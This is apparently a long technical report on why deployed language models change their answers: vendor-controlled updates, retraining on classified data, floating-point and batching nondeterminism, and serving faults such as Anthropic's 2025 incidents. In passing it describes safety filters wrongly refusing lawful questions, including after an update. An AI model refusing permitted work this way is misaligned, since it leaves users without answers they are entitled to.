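| | Microsoft's GPT-4 (2024) | OpenAI's agreement (2026) | Google's air-gapped Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Users cannot change them; authority to replace them not public | OpenAI supplies them; authority to replace them not public | Google supplies them; the infrastructure operator installs them |
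| System prompt | Not public | Not public | Probably the customer's application builders |
| Filters | Not public | OpenAI runs and updates them | Not public; Google would supply any that are built in |
| Retrieval data | The agencies' files | Not public | The customer |
| Inference software | Runs in Microsoft's cloud; authority to change it not public | Not public | Google writes it; the infrastructure operator installs it |
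| How an update arrives | Not public | OpenAI updates the classifiers; the route for everything else is not public | On a portable drive, followed by a command on site |
| Can the customer refuse it? | Not public | Not public | It can delay; the policy requires every minor version within 120 days |
| Can the customer reverse it? | Not public | Not public | The support policy gives no such right |

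The entry for Gemini's system prompt is an inference. Programs on the platform reach the model through an API, and whoever writes such a program normally writes the system prompt too.

The public record leaves many gaps in the table. The most important entry for predictability is whether the customer can refuse a new version, and public sources don't show this for either cloud deployment. Government buyers can presumably find the answer in their contracts, but analysts who use the system and outside researchers who want to judge it mostly cannot.

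Having the hardware on site also doesn't necessarily let a customer decide when its model changes. A customer running Gemini on its own premises must upgrade whenever Google releases a minor version, while a customer using another company's cloud could keep the same version for years if its contract allowed it.

### Training on classified data

All three arrangements assume that the developer supplies the weights and that nobody changes them after delivery. In March 2026 MIT Technology Review reported that the Pentagon was discussing a plan to change this by letting AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* summarises the report, which relied on an unnamed defence official. A copy of the model would be trained on the data in a data centre accredited for classified work. The Pentagon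 would still own the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with a clearance. The Pentagon planned to try the training first on unclassified data, such as commercial satellite images.

The attraction is accuracy. A model that had learned from old battlefield assessments might recognise a situation that no public text describes. But training would produce a new model, for reasons that follow from how it works. The software shows the model an example, measures how far its prediction was from the right text, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error:

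new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

The gradient measures how the error would respond to a small change in a weight, and the learning rate sets the size of the step. The model uses the same weights to answer very different prompts, so a step that improves predictions about troop movements also slightly shifts the scores for unrelated prompts.

In the earlier summary that began "An attack is", the logits were 2 for "possible", 1 for "likely" and 0 for "certain". If the classified assessments use "likely" much more often than public texts do, and training raises its logit to 2.2, the probability of "likely" at temperature 1 would rise from 24.5% to 51.8%, while that of "possible" would fall from 66.5% to 42.4%. With greedy decoding, the model would switch from always writing "possible" to always writing "likely".

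Further training inside a classified network can change how a model words its answers, even if nobody makes a mistake. The new wording may be better, but any evaluation done outside the network applies only to the old weights. If the retrained model starts dropping source warnings, the developer cannot reproduce the fault on its own machines, because the new weights may contain secrets and have to stay inside. Only people with access to the classified data centre can test the new model, so they have to repeat the outside evaluation or do without one.

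Some training methods leave the original weights unchanged and add a small set of new ones. The combined model still needs its own tests, but the operator can remove the new weights to get the evaluated model back. If training overwrites the original weights, the operator needs an untouched copy of them to do this.

Retrieval is easier to undo than training. When a model only looks documents up, an administrator can delete a report from the index and the model stops using it. The search tool can also check each user's clearance before it passes a document on. Once a report has influenced the weights, no one can reliably remove that report alone, and the weights contain no check on who is asking. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* cites the AI policy researcher Aalok Mehta on the resulting risk of secrets leaking between departments that share a model.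 Chappell had given much the same reason for keeping GPT-4 static.

The plan would also divide authority over the weights in a new way, because the developer would supply the base model and the Department would supply the training data. The Decoder's summary covers who would own the data, but not who would own the trained weights or who could order more training. When the developer releases a better base model, it won't have been trained on the classified data. The Department would then have to repeat the training and tests or keep the older model.

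### Fast repairs and unannounced changes

If a filter starts blocking lawful questions about a nerve agent on the night a unit needs answers, a cleared engineer might correct the classifier within hours under an arrangement like OpenAI's. On Google's air-gapped platform, the fix for a fault in Google-supplied software has to wait for a release, delivery on a drive and a maintenance window. If the refusal comes from Claude Gov's weights, Anthropic has to train and deliver a new model.

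A vendor that can make this repair in hours can introduce a fault just as quickly. If a filter wrongly blocks one legitimate prompt in 1,000, and an update meant to catch more misuse raises this to one in 200, a headquarters that sends 2,000 legitimate prompts a day goes from two wrongful refusals to ten. The vendor chooses the date of this change. The system passed its acceptance tests with the old filter, and until someone counts the refusals, users have only an impression that it refuses more often.

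Supporters of vendor control can reply that a frozen system is also unsafe, because it keeps every fault it had at installation and gives attackers longer to study its security holes. OpenAI adds that its own staff can notice misuse that a contract alone would not prevent. These are good reasons to let vendors make changes, but weaker reasons to let them do so unannounced, because a vendor can repair a filter in an hour and still record the change, tell the users and keep the previous filter ready. OpenAI's published terms do not mention a duty to do any of this.

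Unannounced changes can also happen when the vendor has no access to the system. Under Google's policy, only infrastructure operators can see which release is installed. After an upgrade, the people who build and use an application on the platform may find that its answers have changed, with no version number to show that the system was upgraded, so the operator has to tell them.

The right balance between speed and caution probably differs from one part of the system to another. A filter is a separate component, and an operator can restore the old one in minutes, which is a good reason to allow fast updates. New weights can alter any answer, which is a reason to update them on a slow schedule and with the customer's consent. During an operation even a filter update is risky, and a customer could reasonably insist that nothing change until the operation ends, though it would then have to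 tolerate any fault it discovered in the meantime.

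## Why one model gives different answers to the same prompt

The same prompt might get a different answer tomorrow, even if a customer could freeze every part of its system. This happens with greedy decoding too, because computers round almost every number they handle and a tiny rounding difference occasionally changes a word.

### A thousand answers about Richard Feynman

In September 2025 the American company Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B, an open-weights model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, using greedy decoding and a limit of 1,000 tokens per answer. The company's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times.

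All the answers began with the same 102 tokens, which ended "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". They first differed at the next token, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

Both versions are correct, because Queens is part of New York City. But the cause of the difference is unrelated to meaning, so the model could also vary between "possible" and "likely" in an intelligence summary.

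The company then changed how the serving software did its arithmetic, kept the weights and prompt the same, and repeated the test. All 1,000 answers were identical. This is strong evidence that the arithmetic had caused the differences, but one prompt and one model are too few to estimate how often answers diverge in general.

### Why rounding depends on the order of addition

Language models do most of their arithmetic in floating point, a format that keeps a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent for the size. If the format kept three digits, 1,230 + 23.4 would come out as 1,250, because there would be no room for all of 1,253.4. The computer rounds like this after every addition, so the total can depend on which numbers it adds first:

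(0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 = 0

0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) = 0.1

In floating-point arithmetic, adding 0.1 to 10^20 leaves it unchanged, so subtracting 10^20 afterwards gives 0. If 10^20 is subtracted before the 0.1 is added, the result is 0.1. The order of addition can also change the total for less extreme numbers, though by a smaller amount. Thinking Machines Lab added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

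Models usually run in short formats to save memory and time. A common one is bfloat16, which uses 16 bits per number. Near 12, the values that bfloat16 can represent are 0.0625 apart, so it has nothing between 12 and 12.0625. Longer or differently divided formats have finer steps:

| Format | Bits per number | Step between neighbouring values near 12 |
|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | 16 | 0.0625 |
| float16 | 16 | 0.0078 |
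| float32 | 32 | 0.00000095 |

GPUs, the graphics processors that run most language models, often add in float32 and round the total to bfloat16 when they store it. Adding the same numbers in a different order may change the float32 total by less than a millionth. The two totals usually round to the same bfloat16 value, but if they fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary, the stored results differ by a full bfloat16 step. The model's next layer then starts from a slightly different number.

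### How other people's requests change the order

Most modern kernels, the small programs that each carry out one operation on a GPU, add numbers in a fixed order. A server that receives exactly the same set of requests therefore returns exactly the same answers. When Thinking Machines Lab ran the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, every result matched to the last bit. This is evidence against a popular explanation for varying answers, which is that a GPU does thousands of additions at once and combines the results in whatever order they finish.

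A server processes several requests together in a batch because this makes better use of the GPU. No user controls the whole batch, and its size depends on how busy the server is. Kernels divide the work differently for large and small batches.

Suppose one step in processing each request adds 1,000 numbers. If the batch is large, each GPU core can take one request and add its numbers from start to finish. With only one request, that method would leave most cores idle, so the kernel gives 250 numbers to each of four cores and then adds the four subtotals. Both methods are correct, but they round at different points.

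A server is batch-invariant if a request's result does not depend on which other requests the server processes in the same batch. Ordinary servers are not, so a user on a restricted network may get a different answer depending on how many colleagues are using the model at that moment.

A different answer to the same prompt doesn't normally mean that a colleague's text has leaked into it. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, varied the other requests in a batch and found that their number affected the result but their content never did. Some 8-bit formats may be exceptions. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) points out that these formats choose a single rounding scale for the whole batch, so other people's text can influence the rounding, though not in any way that a user could read.

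A person working alone can also see the effect. When a conversation continues, the server may reuse stored results from earlier turns instead of recomputing them. As Xin and colleagues explain, this changes how the software groups a request's numbers, so the answer can depend on whether the server still had the beginning of the conversation stored.

Cankaya found that the popular explanation is right for some quantized-model kernels, which do add numbers in whatever order the cores finish. With one such kernel, an 8-billion-weight Qwen model gave different probabilities when he repeated exactly the same run. The variation disappeared with another kernel. Small devices in the field are likely to run quantized models, so their operators should check which kernel the software uses.

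### How a rounding error becomes a different answer

A rounding difference changes the text only when two tokens are almost equally probable. Suppose "possible" and "likely" have nearly equal logits in the intelligence summary. The table shows their logits when the server is quiet and when it is busy.

| Next token | Quiet server | Stored in bfloat16 | Busy server | Stored in bfloat16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
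| possible | 12.040 | 12.0625 | 12.025 | 12 |
| likely | 12.020 | 12 | 12.035 | 12.0625 |

The two orders of addition move each logit by only 0.015, but that is enough to change which word ranks first. With greedy decoding, the summary reads "An attack is possible" on the quiet server and "An attack is likely" on the busy one. If both logits had rounded to 12, they would have tied, and the software would have chosen by an arbitrary rule, such as taking the token that comes first in the vocabulary.

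Exact ties between the top two logits are common. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) ran 100 school maths problems through a small model in bfloat16 and float16 on the same hardware. The answers to 59 problems diverged. In 30 of those cases, the top two logits were exactly tied in bfloat16 at the point of divergence. Among comparable answers that agreed, the median gap between the top two logits was about 5.9, far too wide for rounding to reverse their order.

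One changed token affects everything after it, because the model generates each token from all the text so far, including its own output. After writing "likely" in the summary, the model may recommend precautions that would look odd after "possible". When answers diverged in the experiment by Du and colleagues, the two versions differed in length by 34 tokens on average and by 236 at most.

Length also makes a divergence more probable. If each token has a 0.1% chance of diverging, the chance that an answer of 1,000 tokens diverges somewhere is

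1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%

Two answers have about a 10% chance of diverging within 100 tokens and are almost certain to diverge within 10,000. This calculation assumes that every token carries the same independent risk, but in practice the risk is almost entirely at near-ties between candidate tokens. The Feynman answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, and 0.8% of them diverged at the next one.

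### How much accuracy changes with the hardware

The examples so far have concerned wording. It is harder to determine whether a model also gets more questions right on one machine than on another. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to do so systematically in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*. The study appeared at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference, as *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*.

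The experiment used four models with 7 or 8 billion weights. Two were reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. Each model ran in 12 configurations that combined two types of Nvidia GPU (the A100 and the L40S), two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32 requests. For each model, the weights, prompts and greedy decoding stayed the same.

The spread was widest on AIME'24, a set of 30 problems from an American mathematics competition. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy (in percentage points) and answer length (in tokens) across the 12 configurations.

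| Model | Accuracy, bfloat16 | Accuracy, float16 | Accuracy, float32 | Length, bfloat16 | Length, float32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 | 9,190 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 | 9,349 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 | 211 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 | 119 | 0 |

The study's abstract describes the largest figures as variation of "up to 9%" in accuracy and a difference of 9,000 tokens in response length. These figures are standard deviations, so the gap between the best and worst configurations must be larger. For the first model in the table, the accuracy gap must be at least six of the 30 problems, so a laboratory and a customer could run the same files with greedy decoding and report scores 20 percentage points apart.

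But the test had only 30 problems, so one changed answer moves the score by more than three points. On a set of 500 maths problems, the same model's accuracy had a standard deviation of only about one point, although the model wrote at least two different responses to almost every problem across the 12 configurations. Most of the differences in wording did not change the final answer or cancelled out in the overall score.

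Xin and colleagues found the same pattern in larger models. They gave 1,319 school maths problems to a server at three levels of load and changed nothing else. The text of Qwen3-30B's answers changed on 790 problems, the final answer changed on 33, and accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0%. For Llama-3.1-70B, the text changed on 484 problems and the final answer on 16.

So rounding prevents identical text, the strictest kind of predictability, far more often than it changes the overall distribution of right and wrong answers. That will reassure someone who chooses a model by its average score, but not an analyst who depends on one particular answer, since 33 of those problems got a different result depending on how busy the server was.

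Yuan and colleagues traced the differing answers to near-ties between possible next words. In one example, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, but in another run "have" led by 0.01 percentage points. Float32 almost eliminated the problem, but it doubled memory use and running time compared with bfloat16. Their compromise, LayerCast, stores the weights in 16 bits and converts them to float32 just before each multiplication. It uses 34% less memory than full float32, and fewer than 3.4% of the answers still diverged.

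The tests did not include models with more than 70 billion weights, so the size of the effect in the largest models is uncertain. The Feynman experiment does show, though, that such models give different answers to the same prompt.

### Making the arithmetic independent of the batch

Thinking Machines Lab got its 1,000 identical answers by rewriting the three operations in a language model that add up long lists of numbers. Each rewritten operation adds a request's numbers in the same order, however many other requests are in the batch.

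**Normalisation** rescales a list of numbers inside the model to keep them at a manageable size. The kernel squares the numbers, averages the squares and divides each original number by the square root of that average. When the batch is small, a fast kernel splits the sum among several cores. The batch-invariant version always computes the whole sum on one core. This leaves some cores idle but adds little delay, because small batches finish quickly anyway.

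**Matrix multiplication** takes up most of the computing time. The kernel cuts the result into rectangular tiles and gives each core a tile. If there are too few tiles to keep the GPU busy, a fast kernel also splits the sums within each tile. It may also switch to a different hardware instruction, which can add numbers in a different order. The batch-invariant version uses the same tile size and instruction for every batch. It ran about 20% slower than Nvidia's standard library.

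**Attention** lets each token draw on the tokens before it, and it is the hardest of the three operations to fix. The server stores data about earlier tokens in the KV cache. Suppose a kernel works in blocks of 32 tokens, with 80 tokens in the cache and 48 new ones. If it handles the two groups separately, it needs three blocks for the cached tokens and two for the new ones. If all 128 tokens had arrived together, they would have filled four blocks, and the sums would have rounded differently. Putting the new tokens into the cache before the calculation starts solves this.

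For long texts, the kernel also has to split the sum among cores to finish in reasonable time. A fast kernel sets the number of pieces based on how many will keep the GPU busy, so it might cut 1,000 tokens into four pieces of 250 at one moment and into a different number at another. The batch-invariant kernel instead fixes the size of each piece, for example at 256 tokens, which gives three full pieces and one of 232. The cuts then depend only on the length of the text.

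### What repeatability costs

Thinking Machines Lab timed a model with 8 billion weights producing 1,000 short answers on one GPU. This took 26 seconds with the ordinary software and 55 seconds with the company's first deterministic version. A better attention kernel cut the deterministic time to 42 seconds, still 62% longer than with the ordinary software. The company had not tried very hard to optimise the code.

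Two widely used open-source serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, have since added deterministic modes. Xin and colleagues tested these modes in 2026 on servers with four GPUs and found that each token took between 1.67 and 10.3 times as long as in the standard mode. The largest slowdowns occurred on overloaded servers, so a lightly used system should slow down less. *BlockLock* (2026) reports that vLLM's deterministic mode more than doubled response times in its tests.

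The slowdown can also affect people who never asked for repeatable answers. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a server handling 11 requests, only one of which needed a deterministic answer. The whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and total output fell by 56%.

Researchers are finding methods with less overhead. Xin and colleagues keep the fast kernels but fix in advance which one the server uses, and report response times 1.04 to 1.17 times the standard. But their system needs tuning for the expected traffic, and settings tuned for one kind of work made another kind take up to four times as long. *BlockLock* fixes the shape of the batch instead, with an overhead of 5.4% to 6.9%, and *CoRun* (2026) pads batches so that each stage of the work always has a repeatable shape. These figures come from the inventors of each method, and a customer would want to repeat the measurements on its own machines.

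Much of this effort comes from people who train models, but it also benefits security. In reinforcement learning, one program generates answers and another uses them to adjust the weights, and training can collapse if the two programs round differently. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* describes a training run in which the two programs' results matched bit for bit. It reached higher rewards than a run with mismatched arithmetic, but it was 2.4 times slower.

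On a restricted network, the slowdown from deterministic mode may be acceptable. A headquarters that summarises a few hundred reports overnight can probably wait twice as long, but a unit that needs answers during an operation may not be able to. An operator could turn the mode on only for testing, but the tests would then use different kernels from the ones that serve the analysts, and some of the analysts' answers would differ from the tested ones.

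### What vLLM supports

An operator can turn on vLLM's deterministic mode with a single setting. The project's documentation page, *Batch Invariance*, still described the feature as beta in November 2026. The mode works on Nvidia data-centre GPUs from the A100 onwards and on some AMD and Intel hardware. The developers' list of tested models includes Llama 3, several DeepSeek models and OpenAI's two open-weights models. Qwen3-235B, the model used in the Feynman experiment, is not on the list, but untested models may also work.

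The mode switches off some of the optimisations that make vLLM fast. Even in this mode, when several GPUs share each matrix multiplication and add up their partial results, the order of addition can still change with the batch if the size of those results is not a multiple of 16 bytes. This problem does not affect any model on the tested list.

Even without greedy decoding, a model at temperature 0.7 gives the same answer every time if it runs with batch invariance and a fixed seed. The seed is the starting number for the formula that software uses to draw "random" tokens, and the same seed always gives the same draws. Operators should test this on their own mix of requests, because Xin and colleagues found that seeded answers in SGLang's deterministic mode changed whenever another request in the batch used greedy decoding or a different sampling method.

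vLLM's *Reproducibility* guarantees the same results only on the same hardware and with the same version of vLLM, even with the right settings. This is the most important limit for a restricted network. Batch invariance prevents other users' requests on a machine from changing a user's results, but it does not make results match across machines with different hardware or vLLM versions.

### When the site's hardware differs from the laboratory's

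A developer may test its model on the newest GPUs while the customer's secure building has the previous generation. Nvidia's kernel library picks different kernels for different GPUs, and the circuits that multiply matrices also round differently from one generation to the next. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) compared the A100, L40S and H100 on seven test calculations. Even with LayerCast, which does the arithmetic in float32, none of the seven gave bit-identical results on all three GPUs.

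Installation can introduce a difference because some software tests several kernel settings on the local machine and keeps the fastest. When Cooper and colleagues ran such a search on the three GPUs, it chose the same setting on all three for only three of nine calculations. Repeating the search on one GPU changed the choice for one of the nine, because two settings were almost equally fast. Reinstalling the same software on the same machine could therefore change the arithmetic slightly.

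Cankaya worked out which differences matter by changing one condition at a time:

| Difference between laboratory and site | Effect on the model's numbers |
|---|---|
| Another card of the same GPU model | None |
| Minor firmware differences | None |
| Whole layers spread over more GPUs | None |
| Each matrix split over more GPUs | Can change them |
| Another GPU model | Changes them |
| Major update of the kernel library | Changes internal values by 1% to 5% |
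| Another numerical precision | Changes them most |

Customers who can choose their equipment can match the laboratory's results to the last bit if they buy the same GPU model, install the same software versions and split the model in the same way. The batch size must also match, unless the software is batch-invariant. Laboratories often run tests in large batches to save time, while a soldier's device answers one prompt at a time.

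A customer that can't make its machines identical should match their numerical precision first. Serving software may convert a model to bfloat16 on one machine and float16 on another, depending on its default settings. Du and colleagues found that between 49% and 100% of answers differed between the two formats on the same hardware, depending on the model and the task. One model with 3 billion weights got 19% of the maths problems right in one format and wrong in the other. A technician can prevent the mismatch by explicitly setting the same format on each machine.

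Researchers are also trying to get identical results from different types of GPU. Cooper and colleagues wrote matrix multiplication kernels that avoid the specialised circuits and add numbers in an order that depends only on the size of the matrices. The results were identical on all three GPU types, and the kernels ran 1.17 to 3.1 times faster than LayerCast. The kernels don't cover attention or normalisation, so a complete model could still give different results on different GPUs, and the tests used small models on single GPUs.

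Until such methods mature, a customer with different hardware should assume that individual answers will differ from the laboratory's. Average scores on a large test set will probably be similar, but scores on a few dozen problems may not be. The customer would have to compare the two sets of outputs statistically to confirm that the installed model is the one the laboratory tested.

### What repeatable answers are good for

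The main benefit is that an operator who reruns recorded prompts no longer has to allow for nondeterminism, and can treat a single changed word as a sign that somebody altered something. On an ordinary server, the word might have changed only because more people were logged in. Operators would also notice real faults in the serving software, such as those that affected Anthropic's servers in 2025, sooner.

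Repeatability also helps when an auditor does not trust the operator. Cankaya, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants rival countries to be able to check each other's claims about what their AI hardware is doing. If answers vary for no visible reason, a dishonest operator can blame every mismatch on rounding. He argues that auditors can prevent this without the slow deterministic modes, as long as the operator records the batch size, a single number, at each step. The auditor can then repeat the calculation exactly on a matching system.

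He also wrote a program that reproduces the GPU's rounding on an ordinary processor, so the auditor doesn't need to own the same hardware. The program matched the GPU's results for a complete pass through a model with 4 billion weights. Doing this for a model as large as those governments use would be a much bigger task.

A model that gives the same answer every time can still be wrong. In tests by Xin and colleagues, Qwen3-30B scored 93.63% in SGLang's deterministic mode, slightly below its score in the standard mode. It got about 84 of the 1,319 problems wrong and gave the same wrong answers, word for word, on every run.

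A model's answers are also repeatable only when the input is exactly the same, and the input can change without the user's knowledge. The standard template for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date into the system prompt. Cooper and colleagues found that when tests ran past midnight, the new date caused what seemed to be disagreement between GPUs, on up to 37.6% of prompts in one comparison. An operator who reran Friday's prompts on Monday would also see answers change and might suspect tampering. Fixing the date during tests prevents this.

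A small change in wording can alter an answer, just as a changed date can. For example, "Summarise this report" might always produce "An attack is possible", while "Please summarise this report" might always produce "An attack is likely". An analyst who gets the same word ten times in a row may take the repetition as a sign of high confidence, even though the two words were almost equally probable and adding "please" was enough to change the result.

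Sampling would expose this, because ten sampled answers would be split between the two words. For the same reason, Yuan and colleagues recommend that evaluators who have the resources use many sampled runs and report the spread. A batch-invariant server with fixed seeds can give auditors an answer they can reproduce and also show evaluators how much the answers vary, since ten seeds give ten independent answers and rerunning a seed reproduces its answer word for word.

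## Serving faults with unchanged weights

Rounding mostly makes a model switch between answers that are almost equally good, but a mistake in the serving stack can make its answers clearly worse without changing any weights. This happened to Claude on Anthropic's public service in August and September 2025. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains the causes in unusual detail.

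Anthropic offers Claude through its own API and through the Amazon and Google clouds. The model runs on three kinds of chip, Nvidia's GPUs, Amazon's Trainium and Google's TPUs, and each needs its own optimised code. Three faults overlapped that summer:

| | Routing error | Output corruption | Compiler fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Haiku 3.5; possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 |
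| Where | Servers configured for very long inputs | TPUs behind Anthropic's own API | TPUs behind Anthropic's own API |
| Share of requests | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour | Not published | Not published |
| Began | 5 August | 25 August | 25 or 26 August |
| Ended | Fix deployed from 4 September, on all platforms by the 18th | 28 August for Opus, 2 September for Sonnet 4 | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 |

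### Short requests on the wrong servers

Anthropic had configured some servers in preparation for letting Sonnet 4 take in a million tokens at once. From 5 August its routing software sent some shorter requests to those servers, and the answers were worse. Anthropic does not explain why the configuration lowered their quality.

On 29 August engineers made a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers. The change unintentionally sent many more short requests to the wrong servers, and the share of requests misrouted peaked at 16% two days later. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted. The share never exceeded 0.18% on Amazon's cloud and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's.

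Some users fared much worse than these averages. The routing was "sticky", so a user whose request had gone to the wrong server would probably be sent there again on the next request. Suppose 100 users send 100 requests each and 0.8% go wrong, which makes 80 bad answers. If these fell at random, about 80 of the 100 users would see one or none. With sticky routing, a single user could get most of them.

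### Thai words in English answers

On 25 August Anthropic installed a faulty configuration on the TPU servers behind its own API. An optimisation meant to save time then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely fit the context. A question in English might get an answer with the Thai greeting "สวัสดี" in the middle, and a programmer might get code with obvious syntax errors. Anthropic undid the change on 2 September.

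### A compiler fault that dropped the best token

The third fault involved the compiler, which translates Anthropic's code into instructions for the TPU. It affected the last step in choosing a token. Anthropic's servers normally sample only from the most probable tokens, those whose probabilities add up to a threshold such as 99%. To find them, the software has to rank tokens whose scores are spread over many chips.

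In December 2024 Anthropic had noticed that this code sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature 0, and engineers added a workaround. The model computed its probabilities in bfloat16, but the compiler converted some operations to float32 because the chip ran them faster that way. Two steps could then get different results for which token was most probable. In a simplified case, one step rounds the best score from 12.04 to 12.0625, and another step looks for a token scoring 12.0625 and finds none.

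In late August 2025 they rewrote the code to remove the cause and removed the workaround. The workaround had also been hiding a second problem in approximate top-k, a shortcut for quickly finding the most probable tokens. The shortcut was supposed to be inexact only about improbable tokens, but for certain batch sizes and model configurations it returned completely wrong results.

If the software dropped "possible" from the options in the earlier "An attack is" example, the other two words would share its probability. "Likely" would rise from 24.5% to 73% and "certain" from 9% to 27%, so three times as many summaries would contain "An attack is certain", and they would still read fluently.

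The fault appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether engineers had debugging tools on. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, which looks much like the ordinary nondeterminism caused by batching. Anthropic never reproduced the fault on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there as a precaution.

Anthropic also replaced the shortcut with an exact calculation, which is slightly less efficient. The exact version can include a slightly different set of tokens near the threshold, so the fix could change answers that had been fine. Anthropic warns that a few users may need to adjust their settings.

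### Why the evaluations missed the faults

Anthropic ordinarily checks a change with benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance measurements. Engineers also try the model by hand and release the change to a small group first. These checks did not detect the degradation users were reporting.

One reason a benchmark can miss such a fault is sampling error. Suppose a benchmark has 500 questions and the model normally gets 80% right. If 0.8% of requests go to a bad server, four questions are affected. Even if the model fails all four, the score falls by less than one point, which is smaller than the standard error of about 1.8 points. In the worst hour, 80 questions would be affected. If accuracy on those fell to 60%, the score would drop by 3.2 points, which could still be mistaken for chance.

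Anthropic adds that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. A benchmark that marks only the final answer will therefore give full credit to a solution with a Thai word in the middle, although the word would alarm a customer. A simple program that searches English answers for unexpected characters would detect this fault better, because even one hit is informative.

Where a test runs also matters, because a test sent directly to a correctly configured server can't reveal that the router is sending customers' requests elsewhere. Anthropic has since decided to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems to catch errors like the routing one.

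### User reports and the limits on reading conversations

Users began reporting problems in early August, but their reports looked like the usual complaints. By late August they were frequent and persistent enough for Anthropic to investigate. Complaints jumped on 29 August, the day of the load balancing change, but the change seemed routine and engineers did not immediately connect the two. Some users had constant trouble while others had none, and symptoms differed between platforms, so the reports didn't point to any one cause.

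User reports also led Anthropic to widen its search. After reversing the compiler fault on Haiku 3.5, it noticed complaints about Opus 3 that fitted the same pattern.

Privacy rules slowed the diagnosis because they restrict when Anthropic's engineers may read conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback. To reproduce an intermittent fault, an engineer needs the prompt that triggered it, and most of the bad answers were in conversations that nobody had reported. Anthropic kept the restriction because it protects users, and said it would build tools for investigating reported problems that comply with the restriction.

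Customers knew even less. In its first explanation, quoted by Willison (2025) in *Anthropic status*, the company said that "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests had been affected and that the impact had increased from 29 August. Customers could not have learned from this that in one hour about one request in six was affected.

Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) point out in *Test Before You Deploy* that a customer testing a hosted model from outside can't tell whether a changed answer comes from new weights, a new safety policy, the serving system or chance. In their trial, database code from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. They suspect an unannounced infrastructure change, but they ran each of their 25 prompts only three to five times, with no control over the sampling settings, so chance is an equally good explanation.

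Besides the continuous production tests, Anthropic developed evaluations that better distinguish a working installation from a broken one. It also added a check for unexpected characters to its deployment process.

### Later faults with other causes

Users complained about Claude again in spring 2026, and Nolan (2026) covered their reports on 14 April in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* later traced the complaints to the application around the model. The API and the servers behind it were working normally.

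- **Less reasoning by default.** On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default effort in Claude Code from high to medium to shorten long waits. It reversed this on 7 April after users said they preferred better answers.
- **Lost reasoning.** From 26 March the application was supposed to delete old reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour. A programming error made it delete reasoning at every later turn, so the model no longer had the reasons for its earlier edits and began to repeat itself. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
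- **A new line in the system prompt.** On 16 April Anthropic told the model to keep its final answers to 100 words unless the task required more, and to write even less between uses of its tools. Several weeks of tests had found no problem. A broader set of evaluations later showed a 3% drop on one test, and Anthropic removed the line on 20 April.

Better tests of the servers would have missed all three faults. The second got past code reviews and automated tests, and unrelated experiments masked it from Anthropic's staff. The company now wants more employees to use the exact version customers get, and it runs a broad set of evaluations on each model whenever it changes Claude Code's system prompt. On a restricted network, the customer often writes the system prompt, so an administrator who asks for shorter summaries could cause the same kind of damage.

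The Chinese developer Zhipu AI found a fault that depended on how busy its servers were. Users of its GLM-5 models had reported garbled and repetitive text, but its engineers could not reproduce the problem in a standard environment. According to *Zhipu AI Reveals "Scaling Pain"*, a news summary of the company's account, they reproduced it only after imitating the live system and increasing the load.

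Zhipu used one group of processors to read prompts and another to write answers. The writing side could reassign memory to a new request while the reading side was still storing an old request's data there. The summary mentions no leaks of readable text, but any fault that puts one request's data in another's memory deserves attention on a network whose users have different clearances.

Zhipu also found a warning sign that can be monitored without reading conversations. Its servers save time by guessing several tokens ahead and checking the guesses with the full model. The text was often garbled when the model accepted unusually few guesses and repetitive when it accepted unusually many. The servers now stop an answer when the level of acceptance goes outside set limits.

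*Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes an investigation into complaints about Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. The team tested each type of hardware separately, found slightly worse performance on some older machines and removed them. It also found a sampling error that made the model switch languages mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. An improved feedback command let engineers trace a reported conversation to the exact machine that produced it.

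### The same faults on a restricted network

These accounts all concern connected services, so the following points about restricted networks are inferences. The 2025 faults would not recur in exactly the same form. A site with one server cannot send a request to the wrong server, and the two TPU faults did not affect Claude on the Amazon or Google clouds. But any site can have a configuration error or a compiler bug.

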